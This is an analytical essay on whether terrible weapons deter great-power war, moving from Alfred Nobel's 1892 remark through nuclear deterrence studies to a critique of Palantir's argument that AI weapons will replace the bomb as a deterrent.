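# Does terror deter war? Arguments for and against AI weapons as a deterrent between great powers

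## Nobel's argument and the ideas needed to test it

Alfred Nobel (1833–1896) was the Swedish chemist and industrialist who invented dynamite and whose will founded the Nobel Prizes. In 1892 he told Bertha von Suttner, an Austrian novelist and a leader of the European peace movement, that his factories might end war sooner than her peace congresses. Once two army corps could destroy each other in a second, he said, civilized nations would probably recoil in horror and disband their troops. More generally, Nobel's argument is that sufficiently terrible weapons prevent war because no government would dare begin one. Karp and Zamiska, of the software company Palantir, report that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer recalled Nobel's hope on the morning of the first nuclear test in 1945. They now make a similar case for weapons built on artificial intelligence (AI).

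### Where Nobel's statements come from

Popular histories disagree about when Nobel made the remark about his factories and whether he said it or wrote it. Andrews (2016), in *Did a Premature Obituary Inspire the Nobel Prize?*, has him writing it to von Suttner in 1890, and National Geographic (2017) also has him writing it to her. Klein (2025), in *How Alfred Nobel's Invention of Dynamite Reshaped the World*, dates it to 1891.

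Von Suttner recalled that Nobel made the remark in the late summer of 1892, when she and her husband were his guests in Zurich, straight from the peace gatherings in Bern. She admired the villas around the city, and Nobel joked that silkworms had spun them all. She answered that dynamite factories were perhaps even more profitable than silk mills, and less innocent. Nobel replied with his line about the factories and the congresses. Peter Nobel, a descendant of Alfred's brother Ludvig, gives the same place and year in *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize* (2001), but cautions that Alfred "is said to have told her" this. The editor's notes to von Suttner's 1906 Nobel lecture, *The Evolution of the Peace Movement*, also refer readers to her memoirs for the 1892 conversation.

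The evidence therefore best supports Zurich in 1892. Von Suttner wrote her memoirs at least fourteen years later, so she may have misremembered the exact words. She is less likely to have mistaken a letter for a conversation, since she kept Nobel's letters and printed several in the same memoirs.

The sentence that Karp and Zamiska quote, "The only thing that will ever prevent nations from beginning war is terror", is less well sourced. They date it to a letter that Nobel wrote to a friend in 1891, while he was living in Paris. Their source is *Dynamite and Peace*, a 1958 biography by Edith Patterson Meyer, published more than sixty years after Nobel's death. They do not name the friend or say which language Nobel used, and he corresponded in several. Peter Nobel quotes passages from two letters that Alfred sent to von Suttner in the autumn of 1891, but the sentence does not appear in those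 passages.

It may well still be genuine. Peter Nobel concludes that Alfred did believe in the deterrent effect of modern weapons and often expressed such views to von Suttner. According to a biographical sketch from the publisher H.W. Wilson, Alfred wished to invent a substance or a machine of terrible power, but three years before his death he also wished that all guns could go to hell. He also had a commercial reason to find the argument attractive. In 1887 he applied for a patent on ballistite, a nearly smokeless powder that transformed military explosives, and in 1894 he bought the Swedish gun maker Bofors.

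The Zurich remark is the safer text to rely on, and the more useful one, because it describes a mechanism. Nobel imagined two forces that would "mutually annihilate each other in a second", so neither would have time to win by firing first. He also expected the nations to send their soldiers home afterwards. Governments that practise deterrence today instead keep their deterrent forces ready for as long as the rivalry lasts, and run the risks of keeping them.

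### Nobel's other route to peace

Nobel looked to political measures as well as terror to prevent war. When von Suttner asked him for money in the autumn of 1891, he sent some with a letter, which Peter Nobel reproduces. He complained in it that the peace movement lacked a programme more than it lacked funds. He wrote that calling for disarmament made one almost ridiculous, and that calling for an immediate court of arbitration ran into a thousand prejudices. He preferred modest first steps, including a compulsory armistice. He expected that two quarrelling governments would calm down nine times out of ten if they had to wait before fighting.

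After the Bern congress, Nobel hired a former Turkish diplomat, Aristarchi Bey, to follow the peace movement for him, and worked out a plan for a "League of Peoples". At that stage he rejected an international tribunal because he thought enforcing its rulings would require armed forces.

In a letter to von Suttner of 7 January 1893, a few months after the talk in Zurich, Nobel proposed that all states jointly pledge to attack any aggressor. Von Suttner quoted the passage in her Nobel lecture. Nobel's model was the Triple Alliance, the pact between Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy. He wrote that peace would be safe for centuries if the alliance included every state instead of three.

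A collective pledge also works by frightening the aggressor, but it needs no new weapon, because a government considering an attack would face the ordinary armies of all the others. The difficulty is that each member must be willing to fight over another country's border, and the aggressor must expect it to do so.

Nobel's final will, of November 1895, set aside the peace prize for whoever had done most to bring nations closer together, to reduce or abolish standing armies and to promote peace congresses. Von Suttner, who was hardly a neutral judge, read the will as a sign that he had come to support the peace movement. Still, if Nobel had been certain that explosives would prevent war, he would have had little reason to fund peace congresses.

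### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making it expect that acting would do it more harm than good. Suppose a government is considering seizing an island from a neighbour. The neighbour can threaten to bomb the attacker's ports after the landing, which is deterrence by punishment. Or it can line the beaches with missiles so that the landing would probably fail, which is deterrence by denial. The terror in Nobel's argument is a form of punishment. Many of the AI systems that armed forces are buying deter by denial, because drones and targeting software that help to sink a landing fleet discourage the attacker through the prospect of ordinary defeat.

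If the attacker already holds the island, the neighbour must use a threat to make it withdraw. In the 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling coined the word compellence for using threats to make an opponent do something or give something up. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence, which only requires the opponent not to act, because the opponent has to back down visibly and by some deadline. A weapon that deters a rival from invading may therefore be of little use for making it withdraw.

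Whether a threat works also depends on what the opponent believes. Credibility is how likely the opponent thinks the other side is to carry out its threat. Assurance is the promise, implied in every deterrent threat, not to inflict the harm if the opponent complies. People tend to forget assurance, but if a government expects its ports to be bombed whether or not it invades, the threat gives it no reason to call off the invasion.

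Nuclear strategists added two more ideas. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, usually from missile submarines that the enemy cannot find. A first-strike incentive is the advantage a state expects from attacking first in a crisis instead of waiting. This incentive is weak when both sides have a secure second strike, because the attacker will suffer retaliation anyway. But if both sides keep their weapons in the open, where a surprise attack could destroy most of them, each government has reason to attack before the other does.

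A conflict can also grow more violent without any leader deciding that it should, for example when a patrol fires on what it takes for an attacker and the other side fires back. This is called inadvertent escalation. Long before any crisis, states can also face a security dilemma, in which one state's measures to protect itself make others less safe, so they arm in turn. Von Suttner put this into verse in her novel *Lay Down Your Arms*. Spencer's *Bertha von Suttner's Nobel Peace Prize* quotes lines in which the speaker calls its own armaments defensive and the other side's offensive, and reasons, "I must arm because you must arm".

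### When a threat is large enough

The core of deterrence fits into one inequality. Suppose that an attack is worth G to the government considering it. That government puts the chance of retaliation at p, and thinks retaliation would cost it C, measured in the same units as G. Its expected loss from retaliation is p times C, so the threat deters the attack when

pC > G

All three quantities are the attacker's own estimates, which may be wrong. Some invented numbers show what each of them does.

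| Situation | G | p | C | pC | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weapons, retaliation likely | 10 | 0.5 | 30 | 15 | Yes |
| Ordinary weapons, retaliation doubtful | 10 | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | No |
| Terrible weapons, retaliation equally doubtful | 10 | 0.2 | 300 | 60 | Yes |
| Terrible weapons, threat looks like a bluff | 10 | 0.01 | 300 | 3 | No |
| Ordinary weapons, retaliation doubtful, strong defence | 4 | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | Yes |

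The jump from 6 to 60 is the appeal of Nobel's idea, because more destructive weapons can deter even an attacker who doubts that the victim will retaliate. Dividing both sides of the inequality by C gives p > G/C, so deterrence works only if the attacker thinks the chance of retaliation is greater than G/C. In this example, that threshold is one in three with ordinary weapons and one in thirty with weapons ten times as destructive.

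But Nobel considers only the rise in C. In his example retaliation is certain, because the two army corps die together, so p is 1. In other cases p can fall as C rises, because a government that retaliates with a weapon of mass destruction may receive the same in return. An attacker who wants only an island may reasonably doubt that anyone would take that risk to save it. In the table, C rises tenfold but p falls twentyfold, so the attacker has less to fear than it had from ordinary weapons.

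Denial changes the other side of the inequality by lowering G, which is the value of the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it. If the island is worth 20 and the landing has an even chance of success, G is 10. Defences that cut that chance to one in five lower G to 4, and then even a doubtful threat with ordinary weapons is enough to deter the attack.

Assurance needs a small addition. Suppose the government thinks that it will suffer the same harm C with probability q even if it holds still, perhaps because it expects its rival to attack anyway. Attacking is worth G − pC to it, and holding still is worth −qC. The threat deters only when

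(p − q)C > G

If C is 300, p is 0.5 and q is 0.48, the expected loss from attacking is 150, fifteen times the prize of 10. But the left-hand side, (p − q)C, is only 6, so attacking still looks better than waiting. A government that is already frightened can therefore be very hard to deter by frightening it more.

Leaders do not calculate this way, and they care about things the inequality captures poorly, such as honour or staying in office. The inequality is still a good check on any claim that a weapon will keep the peace, because anyone applying it must identify which quantity the weapon would change.

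### What "AI weapons" can mean

The phrase covers at least four kinds of system, and they change different quantities.

AI decision support is software that finds targets, ranks options or gives advice while a person formally decides. In practice, an officer with a few seconds to approve a list of targets may be deciding very little. An early American example is Project Maven, a Defense Department effort to help analyse satellite and other reconnaissance imagery. Such software destroys nothing by itself, but it can make existing forces faster and more accurate and change what commanders believe is happening.

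An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. A drone that only steers itself does not qualify. In 2022, researchers at Zhejiang University in China flew a swarm of small drones that coordinated as they tracked an object through a dense bamboo forest. Drones like these would become autonomous weapons if someone armed them and let their software choose what to hit. Large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons could raise C, or lower G by strengthening a defence, but they could equally raise G by making an attack easier.

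AI in nuclear command is software in the systems that warn of an attack, help plan a response, carry orders or control a launch. A program that helps a president interpret radar data is decision support, while a system that could fire missiles without an order would be an autonomous weapon with a nuclear payload. The terror comes from the nuclear warheads, so AI adds almost nothing to C. It can affect p by making retaliation more or less certain, and it can also affect the chance of an unintended launch.

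A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Governments can use these models for strategy, such as analysing an opponent or simulating a crisis, and for research, such as looking for flaws in an enemy's computer networks or designing other weapons. Any deterrent effect is indirect, because the rival has to fear what the model might make possible.

Of the four, only autonomous weapons are weapons in the sense that Nobel's explosives were. Anyone who argues that AI will deter war therefore has to specify which kind of system the argument relies on. Reasons for confidence in drone swarms along a coast, for example, don't support putting software in charge of nuclear missiles.

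### The six premises

For terrible weapons to prevent war between two great powers, six things have to be true:

1. War would cost whoever begins it more than it could gain.
2. Both sides know this.
3. Each side believes the other's threat.
4. Neither side can escape the cost by striking first.
5. The weapons act only as leaders intend.
6. The process of acquiring the weapons does not itself bring on war.

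Nobel stated premise 1 and took most of the others for granted. The first three together amount to the inequality from the attacker's side. If the cost is small compared with the prize, going to war is worthwhile. If the cost is enormous but the attacker has never heard of the weapon, or doubts that it works, it still uses the old, smaller C in its calculation. If the attacker thinks the threat is a bluff, p is close to zero, so the expected cost is too, even when C is huge.

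Premise 4 fails when a surprise attack can destroy the weapons meant for retaliation. Suppose a first strike would reduce the damage retaliation could do from 300 to 15, and retaliation has a 50% chance of happening. The attacker's expected loss falls from 150 to 7.5, which is less than a prize of 10. Fear then gives each government a reason to attack first, because it knows how badly it would fare if the other did.

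Premise 5 is separate from the inequality because leaders' calculations can't protect them from a war that none of them chose. A false alarm or a faulty program can start a war however high C is, so more destructive weapons would make such a war worse but no less likely. Small risks of this kind also add up. If the chance of an accidental war were 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 percent.

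Premise 6 concerns the years before both sides have the weapons, when war could break out even if the eventual balance would be stable. A government that sees its rival close to a decisive advantage may prefer to fight while it still can, and a hurried arms programme may convince a rival that an attack is coming.

Each of the six premises is a matter of degree, and the argument can still hold if one is somewhat weak. If C is very large, for example, there can be considerable doubt about p. But a strong premise cannot make up for another that fails badly. A perfectly credible threat does not prevent a false alarm, and flawless machines do not deter an attacker who expects to destroy them on the ground. Such a failure would defeat Nobel's argument without showing that war must follow. Governments also stay at peace because they have nothing worth fighting over, or because they expect other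 states to join the war against them, as Nobel hoped in his letter of January 1893.

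## Whether terrible weapons have prevented wars

Inventors before and after Nobel also expected a new weapon to bring peace. Armies have since used enough of these weapons to give some evidence of whether the inventors were right. The two most important tests are 1914, when the great powers went to war although all of them had machine guns, and the years since 1945, when no two great powers with nuclear weapons have fought a war with each other.

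### Gatling and Tesla

Richard Gatling, a businessman in Indianapolis, patented a hand-cranked gun with revolving barrels in 1862, during the American Civil War. HistoryNet quotes his 1863 sales literature, which assured buyers that no troops would stand up to the gun because "men will not fight on such terms of inequality". In an 1877 letter he described a more modest aim. He had watched the dead come home from the front, most of them killed by disease, and thought that armies could be smaller if one man with the gun did the work of a hundred.

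The claim in the sales literature holds only while one side has the gun and the other doesn't, and Gatling spent decades selling it to almost anyone. China and Japan both bought his guns and went to war with each other in 1894. Even where only one side had the gun, the other often fought anyway. American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* (2025) describes an encounter in 1879 in which a single British Gatling killed 473 Zulus within minutes. HistoryNet reports that late in life Gatling sometimes regretted the invention.

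Nikola Tesla, the electrical engineer, also hoped to end war with a machine, but his was defensive. In July 1934 he announced a particle beam that would bring down 10,000 aircraft from 250 miles away. PBS's *A Weapon to End War* reports that he promised it would make war impossible by giving every country an "invisible Chinese wall". This is deterrence by denial. Giving the beam to every country matters because a single country behind such a wall could attack its neighbours without fearing retaliation. Tesla sent his plans to several governments in 1937, but nobody built the beam, so his prediction remains untested.

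### Why 1914 counts against the prediction

In 1884 Hiram Maxim invented a gun that used its own recoil to reload and fire. American Heritage notes that all the nations that fought in the First World War used Maxim's principle, so the inequality that Gatling had relied on was gone by 1914. The governments went to war even though they had the weapon and knew that their enemies had it. Early in the war, they sent enormous numbers of men in frontal attacks against machine-gun positions. The war is evidence that terrible weapons are not enough to prevent war.

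Defenders of the prediction can reply that machine guns were not terrible enough. The reply is fair in Nobel's case, since he had imagined destruction in a second and the armies of 1914 took four years. But unless defenders say beforehand how terrible a weapon must be to prevent war, they can explain away any war by saying that the weapons fell short, and no evidence could count against the prediction.

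Defenders of Nobel's argument do better to reply that the leaders of 1914 misunderstood their own weapons. The political scientist John Mueller points out in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that people widely believed attackers had the advantage and expected a short, decisive war. Recent experience could have encouraged them, since Europeans had mostly used machine guns against poorly armed opponents in Africa and Asia, and American troops had used Gatlings successfully in their attack on Santiago, Cuba, in 1898. So premise 2 of Nobel's argument was false in 1914, because governments did not know that they would lose more in a war than they could gain.

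Historians can rely too much on this explanation. Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, found strong support for the general idea that wars become more likely when attacking looks easy. But *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) compares the same idea with the record of European wars and finds "decidedly mixed" support.

Ignorance is also a poor explanation for the outbreak of war in 1939. By then every government knew what an industrial war was like, and the main powers had poison gas. Mueller argues that Germany and Japan still did not expect to suffer the full damage of such a war, because both had succeeded through bluster and short campaigns against weak or hesitant opponents. A leader who knows that a long war would be ruinous can therefore still start a war if he has a plan for keeping it short.

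### The long peace and the nuclear explanation

The strongest evidence for Nobel's argument comes from the period since 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for four decades and quarrelled over Berlin, Cuba and much else, but they never went to war. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, but China had no nuclear weapons until 1964.

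In articles published in 1981 and 1990, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known argument that nuclear weapons prevent war. As Sanchez (2010) summarises it in *Nuclear Presence and Crisis Escalation Stability*, leaders can see that any fight between nuclear powers might end in nuclear war, so they become careful about starting even a conventional war. Waltz concluded that the probability of war between two nuclear states is close to zero.

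Robert Jervis, who developed the theory of the nuclear revolution, put more weight on second-strike capability. In earlier wars, an army protected its own cities by winning. When both sides can retaliate whatever happens on the battlefield, a country can win every battle and still have its cities destroyed.

If Waltz and Jervis are right, nuclear weapons stopped leaders from expecting a quick victory over another great power, as they had in 1914 and 1939. Before those weapons existed, a general staff could draw up a plausible plan for beating France in six weeks, but once the Soviet Union had missiles that an American attack could not destroy, nobody in Washington could plausibly plan a short war against Moscow with limited losses.

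The theory also implies that states with secure arsenals can relax, but they mostly have not. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023) reviews four recent books that challenge the theory by explaining why nuclear powers still pursue expansive nuclear and foreign policies. This weakens the claim that nuclear weapons end competition more than the claim that they prevent war, since states can compete hard for decades without fighting.

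### Rival explanations

Mueller thinks the peace would have held without nuclear weapons. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and few who remembered it wanted another. The only two states able to start a third world war had been the main winners of the second, and each was reasonably satisfied with what it controlled. Soviet leaders hoped to spread communism through revolution and subversion, and avoided a direct war with the West. Both governments also believed, especially after Korea, that a small war could easily grow into a big one. Mueller compares a nuclear world war to a jump from the 50th floor and a conventional one to a jump from the 5th. The higher jump is more frightening, but anyone who finds life even slightly worthwhile will avoid both.

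Governments did start major wars in 1914 and 1939 because they expected to suffer little, which is a problem for Mueller's comparison of conventional war to a jump from the fifth floor. Mueller replies that the states that started the war in 1939 were dissatisfied. His explanation therefore depends heavily on states being content, and he accepts that it has limits. If a reckless leader like Hitler took over a major power, or a crisis of unprecedented size broke out in central Europe, he thinks nuclear weapons probably would make a world war less likely. He calls this extra insurance against an unlikely calamity. That insurance is worth more when a great power badly wants to change a border.

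He also points to American supremacy. Even if the Soviet army had overrun western Europe, the United States could still have mobilized and worn it down, as it had Germany and Japan. Stalin knew how much the United States could produce because it had supplied him with 409,526 trucks, 1,966 locomotives and more than half a pound of food a day for each of his soldiers. This argument is convincing for the late 1940s, when the Soviet Union had few or no nuclear bombs. It applies poorly to the present rivalry because China now manufactures more than the United States.

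Trade may have helped too. In *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, a US Air War College paper, Steward (2017) points out that nuclear powers are mostly rich and that their economies depend on each other, so they would lose a great deal in any large war. But the European powers also traded heavily with one another before they went to war in 1914. And trade cannot explain why the United States and the Soviet Union stayed at peace during the Cold War, because they traded very little.

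These explanations are compatible, and Mueller says that the peace had more causes than it needed. The peace may also have depended on luck, because leaders came close to war over Cuba in 1962 and warning systems produced several false alarms.

### Counting wars

Some political scientists have used statistics to test this. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) treats every pair of countries in every year as one observation. After controlling for other influences, it finds that the odds of war drop steeply when both countries have nuclear weapons and rise when only one does.

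His estimate implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than two states without nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reanalysed his data with a method better suited to very rare events, and the effect almost vanished. The table uses figures from Steward. A number above 1 means that nuclear pairs were more peaceful.

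| Analysis | Odds of war for non-nuclear pairs, relative to nuclear pairs | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchhaus | about 2.7 million | 893,000 to 8,531,000 |
| Bell and Miller, not counting Kargil as a war | 1.6 | 0.09 to 30 |
| Bell and Miller, counting Kargil as a war | 0.47 | 0.08 to 3.0 |

Bell and Miller attribute the original figure to a computational error. Steward adds that the data make such problems likely because, excluding the Kargil War of 1999 between India and Pakistan, they contain no wars between two nuclear states. Dividing a positive number of wars by zero gives infinity, and software that has to return a finite number can produce a huge, meaningless one.

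The count of zero wars between nuclear-armed countries is also weaker evidence than it looks. By a later count, there were only 1,115 yearly observations of pairs of nuclear-armed countries between 1954 and 2010. If an average pair of countries fights a war once in 2,000 years, one would expect about half a war among the nuclear pairs even if the bomb made no difference.

Bell and Miller's results do not, however, show that nuclear weapons fail to deter. Without Kargil, their interval runs from nuclear pairs being eleven times more prone to war to their being thirty times less prone. The direction of the estimate depends on whether Kargil counts as a war, which in turn depends on about a hundred battlefield deaths. In a summary of the work, Bell and Miller (2013) allow that nuclear weapons may still deter certain wars, such as wars of conquest. That is a large exception, because wars of conquest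 between great powers are what Nobel most wanted to prevent.

In *Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior*, Asal and Beardsley (2007) avoided the problem of irrelevant pairs by studying only international crises. They found that crises involving nuclear states were more likely to end without violence, and that war became less likely as more nuclear states were involved. The result held when they controlled for non-nuclear strength, but they warned that it does not mean adding nuclear states to a crisis would prevent war. Their follow-up, *Nuclear weapons as shields* (2009), covered all crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states held back from violence but that crises were about as common as before. Sanchez's master's thesis used data from the same crisis project and found no significant effect.

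In 2023 Kyungwon Suh criticized Bell and Miller in turn for including every pair of countries and pooling them. Suh's *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* reports a robust deterrent effect once the analysis accounts for differences between the pairs. The data are too thin to settle the question, since reasonable choices of method change the answer this much. On balance the crisis studies and Suh's reanalysis favour some deterrent effect, but nobody has measured its size.

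### Small wars between nuclear powers

Nuclear weapons might prevent large wars and encourage small ones. Glenn Snyder suggested this in 1965, and scholars now call it the stability-instability paradox. If two countries are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, either can risk a limited attack without much fear that it will turn nuclear.

An attacker who seizes only a mountain ridge can treat the threat of nuclear retaliation as a bluff. The victim could still retaliate with its army, but a large counter-attack might start the nuclear war that both sides want to avoid, so nuclear weapons also make the threat of conventional retaliation less credible.

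Jervis doubted that attackers would feel so safe, because they could not be certain of keeping the fighting under control. The paradox holds only if attackers think the risk of nuclear war is low enough to accept but expect their opponent to think it is too high.

India and Pakistan are the standard example. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The next year, Pakistani troops secretly occupied heights near the town of Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. India drove them out in fighting that killed more than a thousand people, but did not send its army across the line.

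Scholars disagree about why India held back. Paul Kapur quotes the Indian army chief of the time, who said that the government wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly thinks that a government facing angry voters and an election would not have cared enough about foreign opinion to hold back, and infers that it feared Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), who compare the two explanations in *No paradox here?*, see no way to decide between them on the available evidence, although an army chief's explanation surely deserves some weight.

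The fighting of 2025 went further. In April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India fired missiles at what it called militant bases, including some in Punjab, far from the disputed territory. It had refused to make such strikes in 1999. Both countries then attacked with aircraft, drones and missiles and struck each other's air bases, until they agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May. Still, neither government attempted anything like the war of 1971, in which India helped to split Pakistan in two. That pattern fits a deterrent that limits violence without preventing it, though the limit seems to have risen.

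India and Pakistan had already fought three wars before they had nuclear weapons, so the weapons may not have caused these clashes. Bailo and Goldsmith tried to estimate how much the two would have fought without the bomb. They built a comparison pair from a weighted average of other pairs of countries, with weights chosen to match the conflict between India and Pakistan before 1990, the year in which they date Pakistan's nuclear capability. From then until 2010, India and Pakistan fought more than the comparison pair, as the paradox predicts. But the same method showed no such increase for China and India, or for North Korea and the United States.

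Nuclear rivals can also fight indirectly, for instance by arming a rebel movement. The Cold War was much less peaceful in Vietnam and Afghanistan than in Berlin, but studies that count only direct clashes between rivals miss indirect conflicts. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added these conflicts to the data and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in them.

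### Reliable or lucky

Even if nuclear weapons helped keep the peace after 1945, they may have done so unreliably. Steward begins his paper with E. J. Smith, the future captain of the *Titanic*, who said in 1907 that he had never been in an accident worth speaking about.

Steward then considers three crises in which he thinks nuclear war was a real possibility: Cuba in 1962, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and Kargil. If each had a 10 percent chance of becoming a nuclear war, the chance that all three would end without one was 0.9³, or about 73 percent. So even if such crises are very dangerous, we should expect all three to have ended without nuclear war.

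Even a long run of years without nuclear war is only modest evidence that deterrence is reliable. The risk of nuclear war might be 0.01 percent a year if deterrence is reliable and 1 percent if it is shaky. At those rates, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the 77 years since the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949 is 99 percent with reliable deterrence and 46 percent with shaky deterrence. Someone who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should now put the chance that deterrence is reliable at 0.99/(0.99 + 0.46), or about 68 percent. That is some reassurance, but not much given the harm a nuclear war would do.

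Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2013) gives a gloomier estimate, putting the probability of a nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50 percent. It covers crises, accidents and conventional wars that might turn nuclear. Experts disagree about how close each incident came to disaster, so the estimate depends on whose judgment is used, and nobody can rerun the Cold War to test it.

Historians can learn a little more by studying what leaders feared at the time, but even this evidence is ambiguous. Mueller notes that during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev seems to have been thinking about the two world wars as much as about nuclear destruction.

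### What follows for a new weapon

An inventor's confidence that a weapon will end war is very weak evidence that it will. Machine guns and poison gas did not prevent great-power war, and nuclear weapons are the only plausible exception. If they did prevent one, it was probably because of features that few weapons share. Everyone had seen what they did at Hiroshima, no general could promise a quick victory over a country that had them, and eventually both superpowers could retaliate after a surprise attack. A new weapon without these features would probably fail to prevent war, as the machine gun did in 1914.

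The great powers that might fight each other today already have nuclear weapons. If Waltz is right, those weapons create all the terror that peace requires, and more terror adds little. If Mueller is right, peace did not depend on terror. Either way, the long peace gives no reason to think that another terrible weapon would make war between these powers less likely.

A new weapon would add more to deterrence against limited attacks, where the nuclear threat is weakest. If India had had sensors that could spot Pakistani troops on their way to the heights above Kargil, and cheap drones that could stop them, Pakistan might have seen no point in sending them. This would have been deterrence by denial, which does not require anyone to believe a threat of nuclear war. But Pakistan could also have bought drones and used them to hold the heights after taking them.

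## The modern case for AI weapons and how the debate over it developed

Karp and Zamiska think that AI will deter war between great powers in this century as the atomic bomb did in the last, and that American engineers have a duty to build AI weapons. Karp is a co-founder and the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, intelligence agencies and businesses. Zamiska is Palantir's head of corporate affairs.

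Karp (2023), in *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, made the case in a New York Times essay. He and Zamiska expanded it into a book, *The Technological Republic* (2025), and in April 2026 the company posted 22 points from the book as *The Technological Republic, in brief*. The argument that runs through these texts has four steps:

1. American military supremacy has helped to keep the great powers at peace since 1945.
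2. AI is replacing the atomic bomb as the basis of deterrence.
3. Rivals will build AI weapons whatever the democracies do.
4. Engineers in the democracies therefore ought to build them, and to keep their countries ahead.

### Supremacy and mutual terror

Karp and Zamiska write that it would be unreasonable to give the bomb all the credit for the long peace, and that the "supremacy of American military power" undoubtedly helped. Palantir is blunter in the 22 points: "American power has made possible an extraordinarily long peace." The goal of Karp and Zamiska's book, *The Technological Republic*, is for the United States and its allies to remain "as dominant in this century as they were in the last".

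This is a different theory of peace from Nobel's. He imagined two armies that would destroy each other, so both governments had a reason to hold back. When one country is supreme, only the weaker country has that reason. Putting some invented numbers into the inequality pC > G shows the difference.

| Who is considering an attack | Expected loss from retaliation (pC) | Gain from attacking (G) | Deterred? |
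|---|---|---|---|
| Either side, under mutual terror | 60 | 10 | Yes |
| The weaker side, under supremacy | 60 | 2 | Yes |
| The stronger side, under supremacy | 3 | 10 | No |

The weaker side is deterred both because its attack would probably fail and because the retaliation would be severe. The stronger side has little to fear, so peace depends on it not wanting to attack. Karp and Zamiska trust the United States with that position. The Chinese or Russian government has no reason to share their trust, and if it expects to be attacked whatever it does, the threat of retaliation will do much less to deter it.

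Karp's use of Thomas Schelling has the same gap. He quotes Schelling's remark that "to be coercive, violence has to be anticipated", and then the lines that describe the power to hurt as bargaining power. He omits the sentence that comes between them in Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), "And it has to be avoidable by accommodation." The missing condition is assurance, meaning that a country that wants lasting dominance has to convince its rivals that they will be safe if they keep the peace. Karp says little about how it could do so.

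The two theories also lead to opposite advice. If mutual terror keeps the peace, each side should want the other to have a secure second strike, but if supremacy keeps it, the leading country should widen its lead. According to History News Network's *On the Eve of Destruction*, American leaders of both parties long described their nuclear policy as a "balance of terror". Their generals, however, often planned for advantage.

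The years since 1945 include periods of both kinds, so the whole stretch doesn't prove either case. Only the United States had the bomb until 1949, yet Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948. In late 1950 the United States had hundreds of atomic bombs and China had none, but China still sent its army against American troops in Korea. Korea is the hardest case to explain for those who argue that supremacy deters war. It also counts against Karp and Zamiska's claim of nearly a century without a great-power conflict, unless China was not yet a great power.

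From about 1970 until 1991 the two superpowers had arsenals of similar size and did not fight, which is consistent with the idea that mutual terror prevents war. After 1991 the United States had no equal, and the great powers still did not fight. American supremacy could explain this later peace, though the great powers also had less to quarrel about. In *Another Bizarre Corporate Manifesto Released Into the Wild*, the international relations scholar Daniel Drezner rejects much of what Palantir says about world politics but mostly agrees with its point about American power and the long peace.

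A supporter can combine the theories by arguing that nuclear weapons deter both sides from total war, while American superiority in other weapons deters smaller attacks. This is coherent and roughly describes the situation after 1991. But it requires that the American lead in AI not threaten the rival's ability to retaliate, because nuclear deterrence would then fail. Palantir does not state this condition in its 22 points.

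In *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren’t Just Greedy—They’re Bloodthirsty*, William Hartung (2025), a critic of the arms industry, quotes Karp and Zamiska's call for a new Manhattan Project to keep "exclusive control" of the most sophisticated AI for the battlefield. He responds that Americans once expected to keep their nuclear superiority too, and that nine countries now have the bomb. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Software should be harder to monopolize than enriched uranium, since a spy can steal it on a portable drive.

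### Whether AI is replacing the bomb

Palantir announces in the twelfth point that the "atomic age is ending" and that "a new era of deterrence built on A.I. is set to begin". *America's Discontent with Democracy* (2025), RevDem's review of the book, reports the claim in equally strong terms: drones, robots and targeting systems will deter great-power war more than nuclear weapons do.

Karp and Zamiska's reasons are mostly about non-nuclear weapons. They expect aircraft carriers and fighter jets to become secondary to software, and swarms of drones to find and kill an enemy at a fraction of the usual cost. All of this could happen without making nuclear missiles any less frightening. Drezner replies that the atomic age is not ending, and that even an AI arms race would not do away with the nuclear one. Taken literally, the twelfth point is wrong, because a single missile submarine can destroy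 many cities within an hour and no swarm of drones can do anything comparable.

The low cost of drones is also a problem for the supremacy argument. A rival can buy cheap weapons in large numbers, so they are a poor basis for lasting dominance. The atomic bomb was easier to keep from others because making it took scarce materials and enormous industrial plants.

The claim is much more plausible in a more modest form, in which AI weapons could deter the limited attacks that nuclear threats deter poorly, while nuclear weapons continue to deter total war. But this is deterrence by denial, so the line about terror that Karp and Zamiska borrow from Nobel does not describe it.

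AI weapons can deter by denial only if they work in combat. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that AI's good results in business may not carry over to war. Commercial AI succeeds where data are plentiful, developers get many chances to train it and companies can rely on the law, but war is rare, confusing and lawless.

Both sides in Ukraine have since deployed large numbers of drones and interceptors with autonomous functions. DW's *Palantir* (2026) reports that Maven, the targeting software that grew out of the American project of the same name, supplied data for many airstrikes in the 2026 war against Iran. There is therefore less reason than in 2023 to doubt that military AI can work at all. Ukraine's drones in particular have inflicted heavy losses on the attacking army of a major power. But Russia kept attacking for years after the drones appeared in large numbers, so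 they are better evidence that AI can help a defender fight than that it can deter an attack.

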